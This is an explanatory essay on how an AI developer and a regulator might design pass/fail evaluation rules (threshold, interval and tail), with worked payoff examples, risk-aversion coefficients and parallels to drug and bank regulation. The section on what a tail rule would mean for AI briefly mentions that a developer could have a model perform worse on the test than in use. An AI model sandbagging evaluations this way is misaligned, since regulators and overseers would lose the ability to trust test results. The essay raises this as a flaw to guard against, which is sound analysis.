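1. The regulator's expected payoff over R′ is at least zero. Adding η times that payoff to the developer's therefore can't reduce the total, so the developer's payoff from R′ is at most the total of h over R′.
2. R\* contains every result where h is positive and none where it is negative. The total of h over R′ is therefore at most the total over R\*.
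3. Over R\*, either η is zero or the regulator exactly breaks even. In both cases the regulator's part of h adds up to zero, and the total of h is just the developer's payoff from R\*.

So the developer can't get more from R′ than from R\*. In the safeguard example, the developer can get at most 0.24 from any set the regulator accepts, whatever its shape.

The honesty condition requires the developer's expected payoff to be at least what releasing everything would bring. If R\* falls short of that minimum, every other acceptable set does too, and there will be no release. The condition can therefore rule out a bargain, as it did with the regulator who wanted 0.85, but it doesn't change the formula and never makes a set with a different shape better.

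### When one party decides alone

If only one party's payoff counts, as when a developer needs nobody's consent, the formula reduces to releasing whenever that payoff is at least zero. The number of cutoffs depends only on how often the payoff changes sign. If the developer's payoff is u(x) = x² − 0.1, it changes from negative to positive once, at about x = 0.32, so the developer uses that one cutoff and releases for any result above it.

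One cutoff can be enough even when the payoff curve doesn't keep rising. The regulator with the payoff 2x − 3x², which rises and then falls, would still use a single upper cutoff, at 2/3, if it saw the result and decided alone. It would need two cutoffs only if the weakest models also did more harm than good.

Attitude to risk also makes no difference to a lone decider who sees the result. Such a decider would release the same models if its payoff curve bent up or down, as long as the break-even point stayed the same. Curvature matters once the developer has to trade results against each other to win the regulator's consent.

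### Why aligned preferences need only one cutoff

Even then, the two sides may end up with a single cutoff. Li and Xu prove in Theorem 3 that if preferences are aligned, the best release rule is a threshold. The proof is short given h. Suppose u and v both rise with x. Since η is never negative, h rises too, so it can go from negative to positive only once. The release set is every result above that point. If both payoffs fall with x, the same argument gives an upper cutoff.

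The formula also implies that when the developer has to make concessions to get the regulator's consent, the cutoff lies above the developer's break-even score and below the regulator's, as 0.4 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. In this case h is zero at the cutoff, so one side gains from release there and the other loses. With rising payoffs, the developer must be the one that gains. If the regulator gained at the cutoff, it would also gain at every higher score and would consent without concessions. When the regulator is the more lenient side, the developer uses its own break-even score.

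The best release set has the same form when the developer doesn't know the regulator's exact standard. Li and Xu assume that possible regulators can be ranked from lenient to strict, with a stricter one getting less from a release at every result. Any release set with some chance of acceptance therefore has a strictest regulator that would accept it, and every more lenient regulator would accept it too. The developer loses nothing by choosing its favorite among all the sets that this strictest regulator would accept. Formula h gives that set when this regulator's payoff replaces v. The set is always defined by a threshold as long as each possible regulator prefers higher scores.

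For example, the developer may be unsure whether the regulator's break-even score is 0.7 or 0.75. A cutoff of 0.4 satisfies only the more lenient regulator, while a cutoff of 0.5 satisfies both. The developer chooses between them based on how likely it thinks each standard is. But if it can offer only one test, it has no reason to consider a rule more complicated than a single cutoff.

Theorem 3 requires both payoffs to move in the same direction over the whole range of scores. It isn't enough for each side to have one break-even score and to prefer release above it. Suppose stronger safeguards annoy some customers, so the developer would gain 0.3 from releasing a model that scores 0.4 but only 0.1 from one that scores 0.5. Suppose also that the regulator would lose 0.3 at the lower score and 0.2 at the higher one. If the price of consent is 0.75, h is 0.075 at a score of 0.4 and −0.05 at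 0.5, so the developer would want to pass the weaker safeguards and fail the stronger ones.

Economists call the condition that prevents this signed-ratio monotonicity. When the regulator is the stricter side, it requires the developer's gain to grow relative to the regulator's loss as the score rises through the range where they disagree. Aligned preferences always meet this condition, but other payoffs may too. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) found that it is closely linked to the standard definition of one person being less risk-averse than another. So when preferences aren't aligned, the number of cutoffs can depend on how the two sides' attitudes to risk compare.

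## Choosing between an interval and a tail rule

When preferences are opposed, the developer's payoff rises with the evaluation result and the regulator's falls. The combined score h(x) = u(x) + ηv(x) then adds a rising curve to a falling one, so it may change direction and cross zero twice. Li and Xu's Theorem 4 shows when this leads to an interval rule and when to a tail rule.

The theorem measures each model by what it is worth to the developer instead of by its test score. On this scale the developer's payoff is a straight line by construction, so any curvature is in the regulator's payoff. There are two cases:

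- If the regulator's payoff is concave on this scale, the best rule is an interval rule or no release at all.
- If it is convex, the best rule is a tail rule or no release at all.

A threshold rule is both an interval that runs to the top result and a tail rule with an empty lower tail.

The proof follows from the shape of h. On the theorem's scale, h is a straight line plus η times the regulator's payoff, and η is never negative. If the regulator's payoff is concave, h is concave too, so it is above zero on at most one stretch, which is the interval of models the rule releases. If the payoff is convex, h is convex and is below zero on at most one stretch, so the rule withholds the models there and releases those on either side.

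Li and Xu also prove that the interval always contains the developer's break-even result. If the whole interval lay below that result, the developer would lose from every release. If the whole interval lay above it, the developer would still gain from a release just below the lower cutoff, but h would be negative, so the regulator would have to lose there. The regulator's payoff falls as the result rises, so it would also lose from every model in the interval and would refuse.

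Li and Xu illustrate the interval case with a manager who wants a worker to take on a task. The worker especially dislikes very hard tasks, so the manager offers one whose difficulty is certified to be within a manageable range. Their example of the tail case is two political parties deciding on a joint policy. If a moderate outcome would mainly help a third party, the two may more easily agree on policies that clearly favor one of them.

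### What risk-averse means here

In a footnote, Li and Xu caution that by risk attitude they mean an attitude toward uncertainty about the state, which here is the evaluation result. The standard measure, from Pratt (2013), *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (a reprint of a 1964 paper), instead describes how people feel about gambles over their wealth.

A company can avoid financial risk and still take risks with how capable its model will be. It might insure its offices and hedge its currency exposure, yet prefer a model that could turn out very strong or very weak to one that is certain to be average. This would make sense if the strongest model on the market attracted most of the customers.

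On the theorem's scale, a wider spread of results means a wider spread in what the model is worth to the developer, so whether the regulator's payoff is concave depends partly on the developer. The regulator's payoff can be linear in the test score but convex on the theorem's scale, as in the tail example below.

### A test that uses both curves

It would be easier to work with the two original curves than to redraw one of them on the other's scale. The following test does this. Li and Xu do not state it, but it follows from their theorem. It requires smooth payoffs, with u rising and v falling throughout. Define

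```
r(x) = |v′(x)| / u′(x)
```

where the primes denote slopes. When the score goes up a little, the developer gains and the regulator loses, and r is the regulator's extra loss per unit of the developer's extra gain. On the theorem's scale, the slope of the regulator's payoff is −r. If r rises with x, this slope gets steadily steeper downward, which makes the payoff concave. If r falls, the payoff is convex. The test is therefore:

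- r rises with x: interval rule
- r falls with x: tail rule
- r is constant: threshold rule

In each case the best rule may still be never to release.

If r rises, each further unit of the developer's payoff reduces the regulator's payoff by more than the last, so the developer does better by giving up the most capable models. If r falls, each further unit reduces the regulator's payoff by less, so the developer does better by keeping the most capable models and giving up some very weak ones instead.

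The same test can be written in terms of risk aversion. Let

```
A_u = −u″/u′        A_v = v″/v′
```

where the double primes denote the rate at which a slope changes. Each coefficient is positive for a risk-averse side, negative for a risk-seeking one and zero for a straight line. The formulas have different signs because u rises and v falls. The proportional rate at which r grows is r′/r = A_u + A_v. If the sum is positive throughout, the best rule is an interval, and if it is negative throughout, a tail. If it is zero throughout, the best rule is a threshold.

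Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, points out that such coefficients have an advantage over plain second derivatives because they don't change when someone adds a constant to a payoff or multiplies it by a positive number. The developer can therefore measure payoffs in dollars and the regulator in expected injuries without changing the sum.

The table applies the test to the payoffs from the background section and to two new pairs.

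| Payoffs | A_u | A_v | Sum | r(x) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = x² − 0.1, v = 1 − 2x² | −1/x | 1/x | 0 | 2 | threshold |
| u = x − 0.5, v = 0.36 − x² | 0 | 1/x | 1/x | 2x | interval |
| u = x² − 0.4, v = 0.52 − x | −1/x | 0 | −1/x | 1/(2x) | tail |

In the first row the regulator is risk-averse and the developer is risk-seeking. These attitudes cancel exactly, so one cutoff is enough and the regulator doesn't need an interval.

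The choice between an interval and a tail rule depends on the sum of the two sides' coefficients, not on which side is more cautious. If the developer's coefficient is 3 and the regulator's is 1, the rule is an interval, even though the developer is more cautious. With coefficients of −3 and 1, it is a tail, even though the regulator is more cautious. Li and Xu describe the interval case as one where the second party is "relatively more risk-averse" than the first. That is correct on their scale, where the first party's coefficient is always zero, but it can mislead anyone who applies it to a raw test score.

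The coefficients are added here, rather than subtracted as they normally are when comparing two people's risk aversion, because the regulator dislikes what the developer likes. The Arrow–Pratt theorem, which Crawford proves, directly compares the coefficients of two people who both want more of the same thing. The right comparison is therefore between the regulator and an imaginary opponent of the developer, who loses exactly what the developer gains. Reversing a payoff turns risk aversion into a taste for risk, so the opponent's coefficient is −A_u. The regulator is more risk-averse than this opponent when A_v is greater than −A_u, or equivalently when A_u + A_v is positive.

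Unlike risk attitudes, the test's result doesn't depend on the scale used for x. If the second row of the table used estimated risk, s = x², instead of capability, the payoffs would be √s − 0.5 and 0.36 − s. The developer would then look risk-averse and the regulator indifferent to risk, the reverse of before. But the change of scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so r is the same for each model as before and the rule is still an interval.

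Whether the rule is an interval or a tail also doesn't depend on how likely each result is. If very strong models become more common, the cutoffs move, but an interval rule doesn't turn into a tail rule.

### The curve of payoff pairs

We can see the same thing without derivatives by plotting each possible result as a point, with the developer's payoff on the horizontal axis and the regulator's on the vertical. As x goes from 0 to 1, the point moves to the right and down, and r is the steepness of its path. The path bows outward, up and to the right, if r rises along the way, and inward if r falls.

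The points where h would be zero lie on a downward-sloping straight line through the origin, and the rule releases every result on or above this line. If a path crosses the line twice, its middle lies above the line when the path bows outward, and its two ends lie above it when the path bows inward.

In the interval example, the weakest possible model is worth −0.5 to the developer and 0.36 to the regulator, while the strongest is worth 0.5 to the developer and −0.64 to the regulator. An equal mix of the two is worth 0 to the developer and −0.14 to the regulator. A model that scores 0.5 is also worth 0 to the developer, but it is worth 0.11 to the regulator. Including moderate models therefore lets the developer win the regulator's consent while giving up less of its own payoff.

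In the tail example, the weakest model is worth −0.4 to the developer and 0.52 to the regulator, and the strongest is worth 0.6 and −0.48. A mix of 60 percent weakest and 40 percent strongest is worth 0 to the developer and 0.12 to the regulator. The mix is better here than the single model that is worth 0 to the developer, which scores about 0.63 and is worth −0.11 to the regulator.

This explains when the best rule is never to release. Jensen's inequality, which Crawford proves, implies that an average of points on an outward-bowed path can't lie above the path. So if no single model benefits both sides, no release set can. Averages of points on an inward-bowed path lie above it, so a deal may be possible even though each model alone would hurt one side or the other.

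When the path is straight, mixing makes no difference. Li and Xu show that a regulator who would reject releasing all models will then also reject every test. An honest test has to pass models worth at least as much to the developer as the average model. On a straight downward path, those models are worth no more to the regulator than the average model, which it already rejects.

### An interval worked through

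Suppose every result from 0 to 1 is equally likely, with u(x) = x − 0.5 and v(x) = 0.36 − x². The developer gains from any model that scores above 0.5 and the regulator from any that scores below 0.6. Call the cutoffs a and b. They are the two points where h is zero, and the regulator must break even between them:

```
h(x) = x − 0.5 + η(0.36 − x²) = 0  at a and b
so                      a + b = 1/η
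and                        ab = 0.5(a + b) − 0.36

regulator breaks even:  a² + ab + b² = 1.08
```

If S = a + b, the last two lines combine to give S² − 0.5S − 0.72 = 0, so S is about 1.135. The cutoffs are then about 0.229 and 0.906, and η is about 0.88. The table compares this interval with three simpler rules.

| Release set | Developer's expected payoff | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
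| Everything | 0 | 0.027 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.112 |
| Above 0.074 | 0.0345 | 0 |
| From 0.229 to 0.906 | 0.0455 | 0 |

The developer would most like to release every model above 0.5, but the regulator would refuse. The best threshold the regulator accepts is 0.074, which makes the developer release many weak models at a loss. An interval from 0.229 to 0.906 is worth about a third more to the developer than that threshold. The developer loses 0.043 by giving up the models above 0.906, but avoids losing 0.054 on those between 0.074 and 0.229.

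The interval runs from 0.229 to 0.906, so it includes models scoring below 0.5, on which the developer loses money, and models scoring above 0.6, on which the regulator loses. In effect, the developer accepts the unprofitable releases in exchange for the dangerous ones.

This only works if the developer doesn't know the exact score either. A developer that knew its model had scored 0.3 would drop the release. The regulator would then expect every proposed model to score between 0.5 and 0.906, and would refuse them all. Li and Xu note that the first party can benefit from committing to learn less, even when learning is free. An AI developer would have to let someone else run the test and report only a pass or a fail, and avoid learning the score any other way.

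A stricter regulator narrows the interval. If its payoff is 0.30 − x², it would reject releasing every model but still accept an interval from about 0.306 to 0.758, worth 0.014 to the developer. If its payoff is 0.25 − x², it gains only from models below 0.5, where the developer loses, so no model benefits both sides and none is released.

### A tail worked through

Now let u(x) = x² − 0.4 and v(x) = 0.52 − x, again with every result equally likely. The developer gains only from models that score above about 0.63, and the regulator only from those that score below 0.52, so no model benefits both.

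Releasing everything is worth 0.02 to the regulator. For it to break even, the models withheld in the middle must be worth exactly 0.02 to it as well:

```
h(x) = x² − 0.4 + η(0.52 − x) = 0  at a and b
so                      a + b = η
and                        ab = 0.52(a + b) − 0.4

regulator breaks even:  (b − a)(0.52 − (a + b)/2) = 0.02
```

The solution is a ≈ 0.131, b ≈ 0.853 and η ≈ 0.985. The rule releases models below 0.131 or above 0.853.

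| Part of the release set | Share of all models | Developer's expected payoff | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.131 | 13.1% | −0.0517 | 0.0596 |
| Above 0.853 | 14.7% | 0.0675 | −0.0596 |
| Both | 27.8% | 0.0158 | 0 |

No threshold or interval gives the developer any gain. The regulator accepts a single stretch of results only if its midpoint is 0.52 or lower. Of all such stretches, the one from 0.04 to 1 has the highest average x², about 0.347, but the developer needs at least 0.4 to break even.

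This bargain can also hold with a stricter regulator, but it shrinks quickly. If the regulator's payoff is 0.45 − x, the rule releases models with x below about 0.058 or above 0.954, and is worth less than 0.003 to the developer. If the payoff is 0.40 − x, it releases no models.

### What a tail rule would mean for AI

In the last example, suppose x is the share of 100 test systems that a model breaks into. The developer wins approval by giving the most dangerous models the same passing result as harmless ones. Of the models that pass, 47 percent break into at most 13 systems and 53 percent break into at least 86. If the regulator could see the scores, it would refuse more than half of the models it approves.

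The rule would also give developers a bad incentive. A model that scores 0.80 fails, but the developer could make it pass by making it better at hacking. This can't happen in Li and Xu's model, where the parties discover x but the developer can't change it. An interval rule has a milder version of the problem. The developer of a model that scores 0.95 has a reason to make it less capable, which the regulator would welcome, or to make it perform worse on the test than in use, which would defeat the purpose of testing.

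Current company policies seem to set upper limits on capability rather than follow tail rules. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as setting capability thresholds above which the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. On this description, none of the three frameworks would block a model for being too weak to offset the danger of stronger ones, or clear a stronger model while blocking a weaker one on the same test.

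In finance, however, economists have found good reasons to group the best cases with the worst. Bank regulators run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a crisis, and then decide how much to tell investors. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, find that a single cutoff is sometimes best, but that sometimes the regulator needs several cutoffs or a nonmonotone rule, under which a better result can lead to a worse grade. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2023), in *Persuasion and Matching*, describe a nonmonotone test that gives the weakest banks the regulator wants to save the same grade as the strongest, then pairs slightly less weak banks with slightly less strong ones, and so on. The weakest and strongest of these banks get the most funding.

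The comparison is limited because in the stress test the regulator hides information from investors, while under an AI tail rule the developer's test would hide it from the regulator. The bank regulator also reports grades honestly, so it can use many of them. An AI developer that could misreport is limited to pass or fail.

Still, the underlying logic is similar. Kolotilin and colleagues study senders who must report honestly, and ask when mixing extreme cases wins a more favorable response than mixing moderate ones. Their main condition requires, in part, that a ratio of the two sides' slopes, similar to r, move in one direction as the state changes. They find the same pattern in work on gerrymandering, where a party draws districts that combine its most extreme supporters with similarly extreme opponents.

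### When the sum changes sign

The test gives a clear answer only if A_u + A_v has the same sign at every result, which is not guaranteed. Crawford notes that the Arrow–Pratt comparison gives only a partial ordering, meaning that for many pairs of payoffs, neither is more risk-averse than the other at every result.

Each time the sum changes sign, the best rule may need one more cutoff, with up to three cutoffs if the sign changes once. If the sum is positive at low results and negative at high ones, the rule may release a band of moderate models and also the very strongest. If it is negative first and positive later, the rule may release the weakest models and a band of fairly strong ones, but not the strongest. The second case could arise if the regulator's losses grow slowly over most of the range and then rise sharply near the top, where a catastrophe becomes possible.

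As an example of the first pattern, suppose harm rises fastest in the middle of the range and levels off once a model can break into almost anything. Let u(x) = x − 0.5 and v(x) = 0.5 − 3x² + 2x³, with every score equally likely. Both sides break even at 0.5, and the sum of the coefficients is positive below that score and negative above it. The best rule releases models that score from 0.164 to 0.5 or from 0.836 to 1, and it is worth 0.012 to the developer. No threshold, interval or tail rule that the regulator would accept is worth anything to the developer, so insisting on one of these simpler rules means no model is released.

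Gaps in the passing range can also have causes unrelated to curvature. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a policymaker who wants many investors to keep funding a bank. Each investor has private information and worries about what the others will do. A pass-or-fail test with gaps can let more banks pass than a single cutoff, because the gaps make it harder for investors to work out together how strong the bank is. They also find that a single cutoff is optimal under weaker conditions with only one investor, which is closer to one developer facing one regulator.

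If preferences are mixed, so that the two sides agree over only part of the range, r no longer determines the shape of the best rule, and it is best to work with h directly. In the earlier mixed example, u(x) = x² − 0.1, less a disaster loss of 3(x − 0.8) at scores above 0.8, and v(x) = 2x − 3x². If every score is equally likely, h is positive from about 0.146 to 0.981, so the best rule is a wide interval. Its lower cutoff is where both payoffs rise with the score and its upper cutoff is where both fall, even though only models scoring between about 0.32 and 0.67 benefit both sides.

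## Judging how developers and regulators weigh risk

The choice between an interval rule and a tail rule depends on how the two payoff curves bend, which a test report doesn't show. The bend depends on how fast profit and harm grow with the evaluation result, and on how willing a company or agency is to accept a wide spread of profits or harms.

Suppose a developer's profit grows with the square of the score, so that a model scoring 0.8 earns four times as much as one scoring 0.4. A company that values every dollar equally then has a convex payoff. But if its board values money by its square root, so that four times the profit is only twice as good, the payoff is a straight line in the score. With π(x) for profit and U for the value the company places on money, the developer's coefficient of risk aversion is

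```
A_u = −π″/π′ + π′ × (−U″/U′)
```

The term −π″/π′ measures the curvature of profit. The rest of the company's coefficient is its aversion to financial risk multiplied by the profit at stake per unit of score. The regulator's coefficient likewise combines how fast harm accelerates with the agency's attitude toward large harms. Studies of risk attitudes usually cover only the attitudes, so they can't determine the shape of a release rule by themselves.

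### What developers stand to gain and lose

A developer's payoff may be convex because the best model may win most of the customers. Suppose a model earns a lot if it beats its main rival and very little otherwise. Its expected payoff then rises in proportion to its probability of winning. If the rival will most likely score about 0.6, that probability climbs fastest near 0.6, so the payoff is convex below that score and concave above it. A race therefore gives a developer reason to gamble if it is behind, but to play safe if it is ahead.

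Limits on liability also push the developer's payoff toward convexity. Suppose a release earns the developer $6 billion times x and does damage of $4 billion times x², and the law caps the developer's payments at $1 billion. The damage reaches the cap at x = 0.5. Just below that score, raising x by 0.01 adds about $20 million to the developer's payoff. Just above it, the same increase adds $60 million, because somebody else bears the extra damage. Bankruptcy works like a cap, since a company can't pay out more than it has.

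These arguments are based on incentives rather than measurements of AI companies. OpenAI's prices for its three GPT-5.6 models rise more between the second and third models than between the first and second, as they would if revenue were convex. But the models aren't evenly spaced in test scores, so the prices don't establish that it is.

Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, cite empirical work showing that most companies are somewhat averse to financial risk. They mention damage to reputation, legal liability, and uncertain or delayed profits. In their study of how companies decide whether to apply for approval, a parameter γ measures risk aversion. It is zero for a company that cares only about average wealth, and they consider values above 0 and up to 1 the most realistic. A company with γ = 1 is indifferent between keeping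 its present wealth and an even chance of doubling or halving it.

How much this matters depends on how large the release is relative to the rest of the company. If γ is 1 and profit grows with the square of the score, the payoff is convex where the release would earn less than the company already owns and concave where it would earn more. A large company with many products may therefore prefer a model whose score is uncertain, while a startup that depends on one launch is more likely to want a predictable one.

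Developers may also resemble their regulators more than expected. In *Perceptions of Regulatory Decision-Making for New Drugs*, a survey of drug manufacturers in South Korea, domestic companies were about as conservative as the regulatory agency, while foreign companies were more willing to approve drugs. But the survey asked what regulators should approve, and companies may answer differently when asked about their own profits.

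### How regulators weigh the two errors

A drug regulator can approve a drug that does more harm than good, or reject one that would have helped. The victims of a wrong approval can be identified, but wrong rejections mostly go unnoticed because the families of patients who die without a drug rarely know that it could have saved them.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worries too much about wrongly approving drugs, partly because it wants to avoid blame. They use a weight w for how much a death caused by a drug counts relative to a death it prevents. A patient with w = 1.5 would barely accept a drug with a 15 percent chance of saving his life and a 10 percent chance of killing him. They favor w = 1, which maximizes the chance of survival. They also think the FDA is too wary of drugs whose risks are unclear.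 If two drugs have the same expected risk, they would prefer the less well understood one, since the regulator can learn from its use and change course. That argument is weaker for an AI model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall it.

Delay can be expensive. After a 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 months in 2003. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the fee laws gained producers $11 billion to $13 billion and consumers $5 billion to $19 billion.

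A heavier weight on harm makes a regulator stricter, but it doesn't necessarily raise its coefficient of risk aversion. In the earlier payoff, 2x − 3x², the public benefit is 2x and the harm is 3x². If the regulator counts harm at one and a half times its size, its break-even score falls from 0.67 to 0.44, but its coefficient of risk aversion at a score of 0.8 also falls, from about 2.1 to 1.7.

The best-known estimates of regulators' attitudes concern how they weigh approving an ineffective drug against rejecting an effective one. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the best clinical trial for drugs against each of 25 leading causes of death. They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from each error, and assumed even odds that a drug works. A standard trial lets through 2.5 percent of ineffective drugs. They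 found that the best trial would let through 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer.

They also calculated how much a wrong rejection would have to count, relative to a wrong approval, for the standard trial to be the best one. If a trial has an 85 percent chance of detecting a drug that works, their formula implies that a wrong rejection counts about a quarter as much as a wrong approval. At 95 percent, it counts more than half as much.

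Probably no official holds these weights. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that medicine took its standard error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing. The best error rates also depend on the initial chance that a drug works. If that chance is 60 percent instead of 50 for a pancreatic cancer drug, the best rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent.

Votes are more direct evidence. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) studied the FDA's outside advisers using transcripts of all advisory committee meetings from 2007 to 2020. A text-analysis program estimated how strongly each presentation favored approval. In the paper's model, members vote yes once they are confident enough that a product is safe and effective, and the confidence they require shows how they weigh approving a bad product against rejecting a good one. A member who values a correct rejection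 three times as much as a correct approval needs to be 75 percent sure before voting yes. The required confidence varied much more from case to case than among members voting on the same case. Other things being equal, government scientists were about six percentage points less likely to vote for approval, and physicians about two points more likely.

Neither study can show how a regulator's payoff curves, because both allow only two possibilities, a good product and a bad one, and two points are too few to determine a curve's shape.

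Beyer, Fasolo and colleagues (2015), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits predict perceptions of benefits and risks*, measured attitudes directly by giving 75 European drug assessors a questionnaire about risks, such as investing in a new business or going skydiving, in five areas of life. No assessor was risk-averse in all five, and most were neutral in any given area. But the study classed anyone within one standard deviation of the average as neutral. If that was the group's own average, as it seems to have been, most members of almost any group would be classed as neutral.

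In a later stage, 59 of the assessors rated the risk of a drug in a mock application. Those who saw more danger in everyday activities tended to rate the drug as riskier, but their own willingness to take risks did not predict their ratings. An official's personal outlook may therefore affect their estimate of harm as well as their feelings about it.

Blame could even make a regulator's payoff convex for the largest harms. An official who would lose their job after any serious disaster loses no more after an enormous one. Like a liability cap, this limits the official's personal losses. The agency may then be very strict about ordinary releases but give too little weight to the difference between a bad outcome and a catastrophic one.

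One answer is to replace the officials' attitudes to risk with those of the people affected. *Technology Assessment vs. Technology Appraisal* quotes Eichler and colleagues' view that drug regulators should accept as much risk as patients would. This is hard to apply to AI because many victims of a cyberattack would never have chosen to use the model.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

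In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking, for society as a whole, in exchange for faster economic growth. In his first model, he assumes that advanced AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. The answer depends mainly on γ, which again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

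With γ = 1, society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption would have grown by 57 percent, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society shouldn't start using the AI, even with γ = 1.

In a second model, AI poses a one-time extinction risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

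| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. With γ at 2 or 3, people today are already close to that limit, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the years gained directly offset the years lost.

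The calculation suggests that the public's payoff from release may well be concave in the model's score. If stronger models mainly make people richer, the benefit flattens as the score rises but the danger doesn't. The case for concavity is weaker if they also cure diseases, because the benefit then flattens less.

The percentages are much less reliable than the pattern. Jones says the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent are made up. He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, although many would consider extinction worse. His models leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay for effective altruists, adds that option. It also includes economic growth that doesn't depend on deploying advanced AI, and finds that such growth weakens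 the case for accepting a high risk.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because so many future people would live longer.

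### A regulator with a fixed limit

Some regulators set a limit, L, and treat all breaches as equally bad. They gain a constant amount from any release up to L and lose a constant amount from any release above it. This payoff is neither concave nor convex, so Li and Xu's theorem on opposed preferences doesn't cover it, but the combined score h(x) = u(x) + ηv(x) still gives the best rule.

Because v is flat on each side of L, h rises with u on each side and drops at L. h can therefore rise above zero once below L and again above L. The developer's best release set can then be an interval that ends at L, plus the highest scores.

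Suppose L is 0.6, every score is equally likely, and u(x) = x − 0.5. The regulator gains 1 from a release within the limit and loses 2 from any breach. Call the lower end of the interval a and the start of the top group b:

```
h = 0 at a:              a − 0.5 + η = 0
h = 0 at b:              b − 0.5 − 2η = 0
regulator breaks even:   0.6 − a = 2(1 − b)
```

The solution is η = 0.18, a = 0.32 and b = 0.86. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones that the regulator would accept.

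| Release set | Share of released models above the limit | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | none | 0.005 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | one-third | 0.015 |
| 0.32 to 0.6, and 0.86 to 1 | one-third | 0.049 |

The regulator's loss is the same whether a model scores 0.61 or 1, but the developer gains only 0.11 from the first and 0.5 from the second. A developer that can risk only a few breaches will therefore reserve them for its most capable models.

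A regulator can in effect adopt the payoffs above without meaning to, by requiring that no more than a third of the models it approves exceed the limit. Lowering the maximum share to 1 percent shrinks the top group to models scoring above about 0.999, but those are still the most dangerous models.

A penalty that grows with the breach solves this problem. Suppose the regulator's payoff above the limit becomes 1 − 15(x − 0.6), which falls from 1 at the limit to −5 at the top score and still averages −2 over all possible breaches. The payoff is now concave, and the best rule is a single interval from about 0.374 to 0.853. The developer does slightly better than before, with 0.054, and the most dangerous models stay off the market. If the developer's own payoff is convex, the penalty may have to grow at an increasing rate.

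### When averages are a poor guide

These calculations assume that each side judges a release set by its average payoff, which may be a mistake if harm has no upper bound. Suppose v(x) = 2 − 1/(1 − x), so that the regulator breaks even at 0.5 and its losses grow without limit as x approaches 1. If every score is equally likely, any release set that includes all scores up to 1 has an average of minus infinity. Safe releases cannot make up for the losses at the top scores, so a tail rule is impossible. In Jones's model, benefits can be unbounded instead. When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds unappealing.

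The two sides may also disagree about probabilities. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their systems will do, and that neither side changes its view on learning that the other disagrees. They model harm as the square of an unknown quantity that averages zero, so greater uncertainty alone raises expected harm. This assumption builds an aversion to uncertainty into society's payoff.

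A release rule can easily handle a dispute over how much harm follows from a given score, because v(x) can contain the regulator's own estimate. The dispute does undermine one alternative, taxing the damage that a model turns out to cause. A developer that expects little damage also expects to pay little tax, and Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax fails to align the developer's choices with society's.

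Disagreement about how likely each score is causes more trouble. If the developer's prior density is f and the regulator's is g, the combined score becomes u(x) + ηv(x)g(x)/f(x). The ratio g/f can change how this curve bends, and so change the shape of the best rule. In the earlier tail example, u(x) = x² − 0.4, v(x) = 0.52 − x, and the developer thinks every score is equally likely. If the regulator instead thinks high scores are more likely, with density 2x, the bargain fails and the developer releases nothing.

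Some regulators deliberately set fixed limits on risk instead of averaging over possible outcomes. Koessler and colleagues give the example of Britain's nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for people to talk themselves into accepting a risk, and helps ensure that someone acts when the estimated risk is too high. But it also gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

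In the fixed-limit example, an absolute ban on breaches would leave the developer with only the models between 0.5 and 0.6, which are worth about a tenth of what it gets when some breaches are allowed. Accepting that loss may be reasonable when nobody trusts the probabilities that go into an average.

### What to ask each side

When preferences are opposed, you can get a first estimate of the shape by asking each side which certain score would be exactly as good for it as a released model that is equally likely to score 0.2 or 0.8. These are the answers for the three pairs of payoffs in the previous section.

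| Payoffs | Developer's answer | Regulator's answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = x² − 0.1, v = 1 − 2x² | 0.58 | 0.58 | threshold |
| u = x − 0.5, v = 0.36 − x² | 0.50 | 0.58 | interval |
| u = x² − 0.4, v = 0.52 − x | 0.58 | 0.50 | tail |

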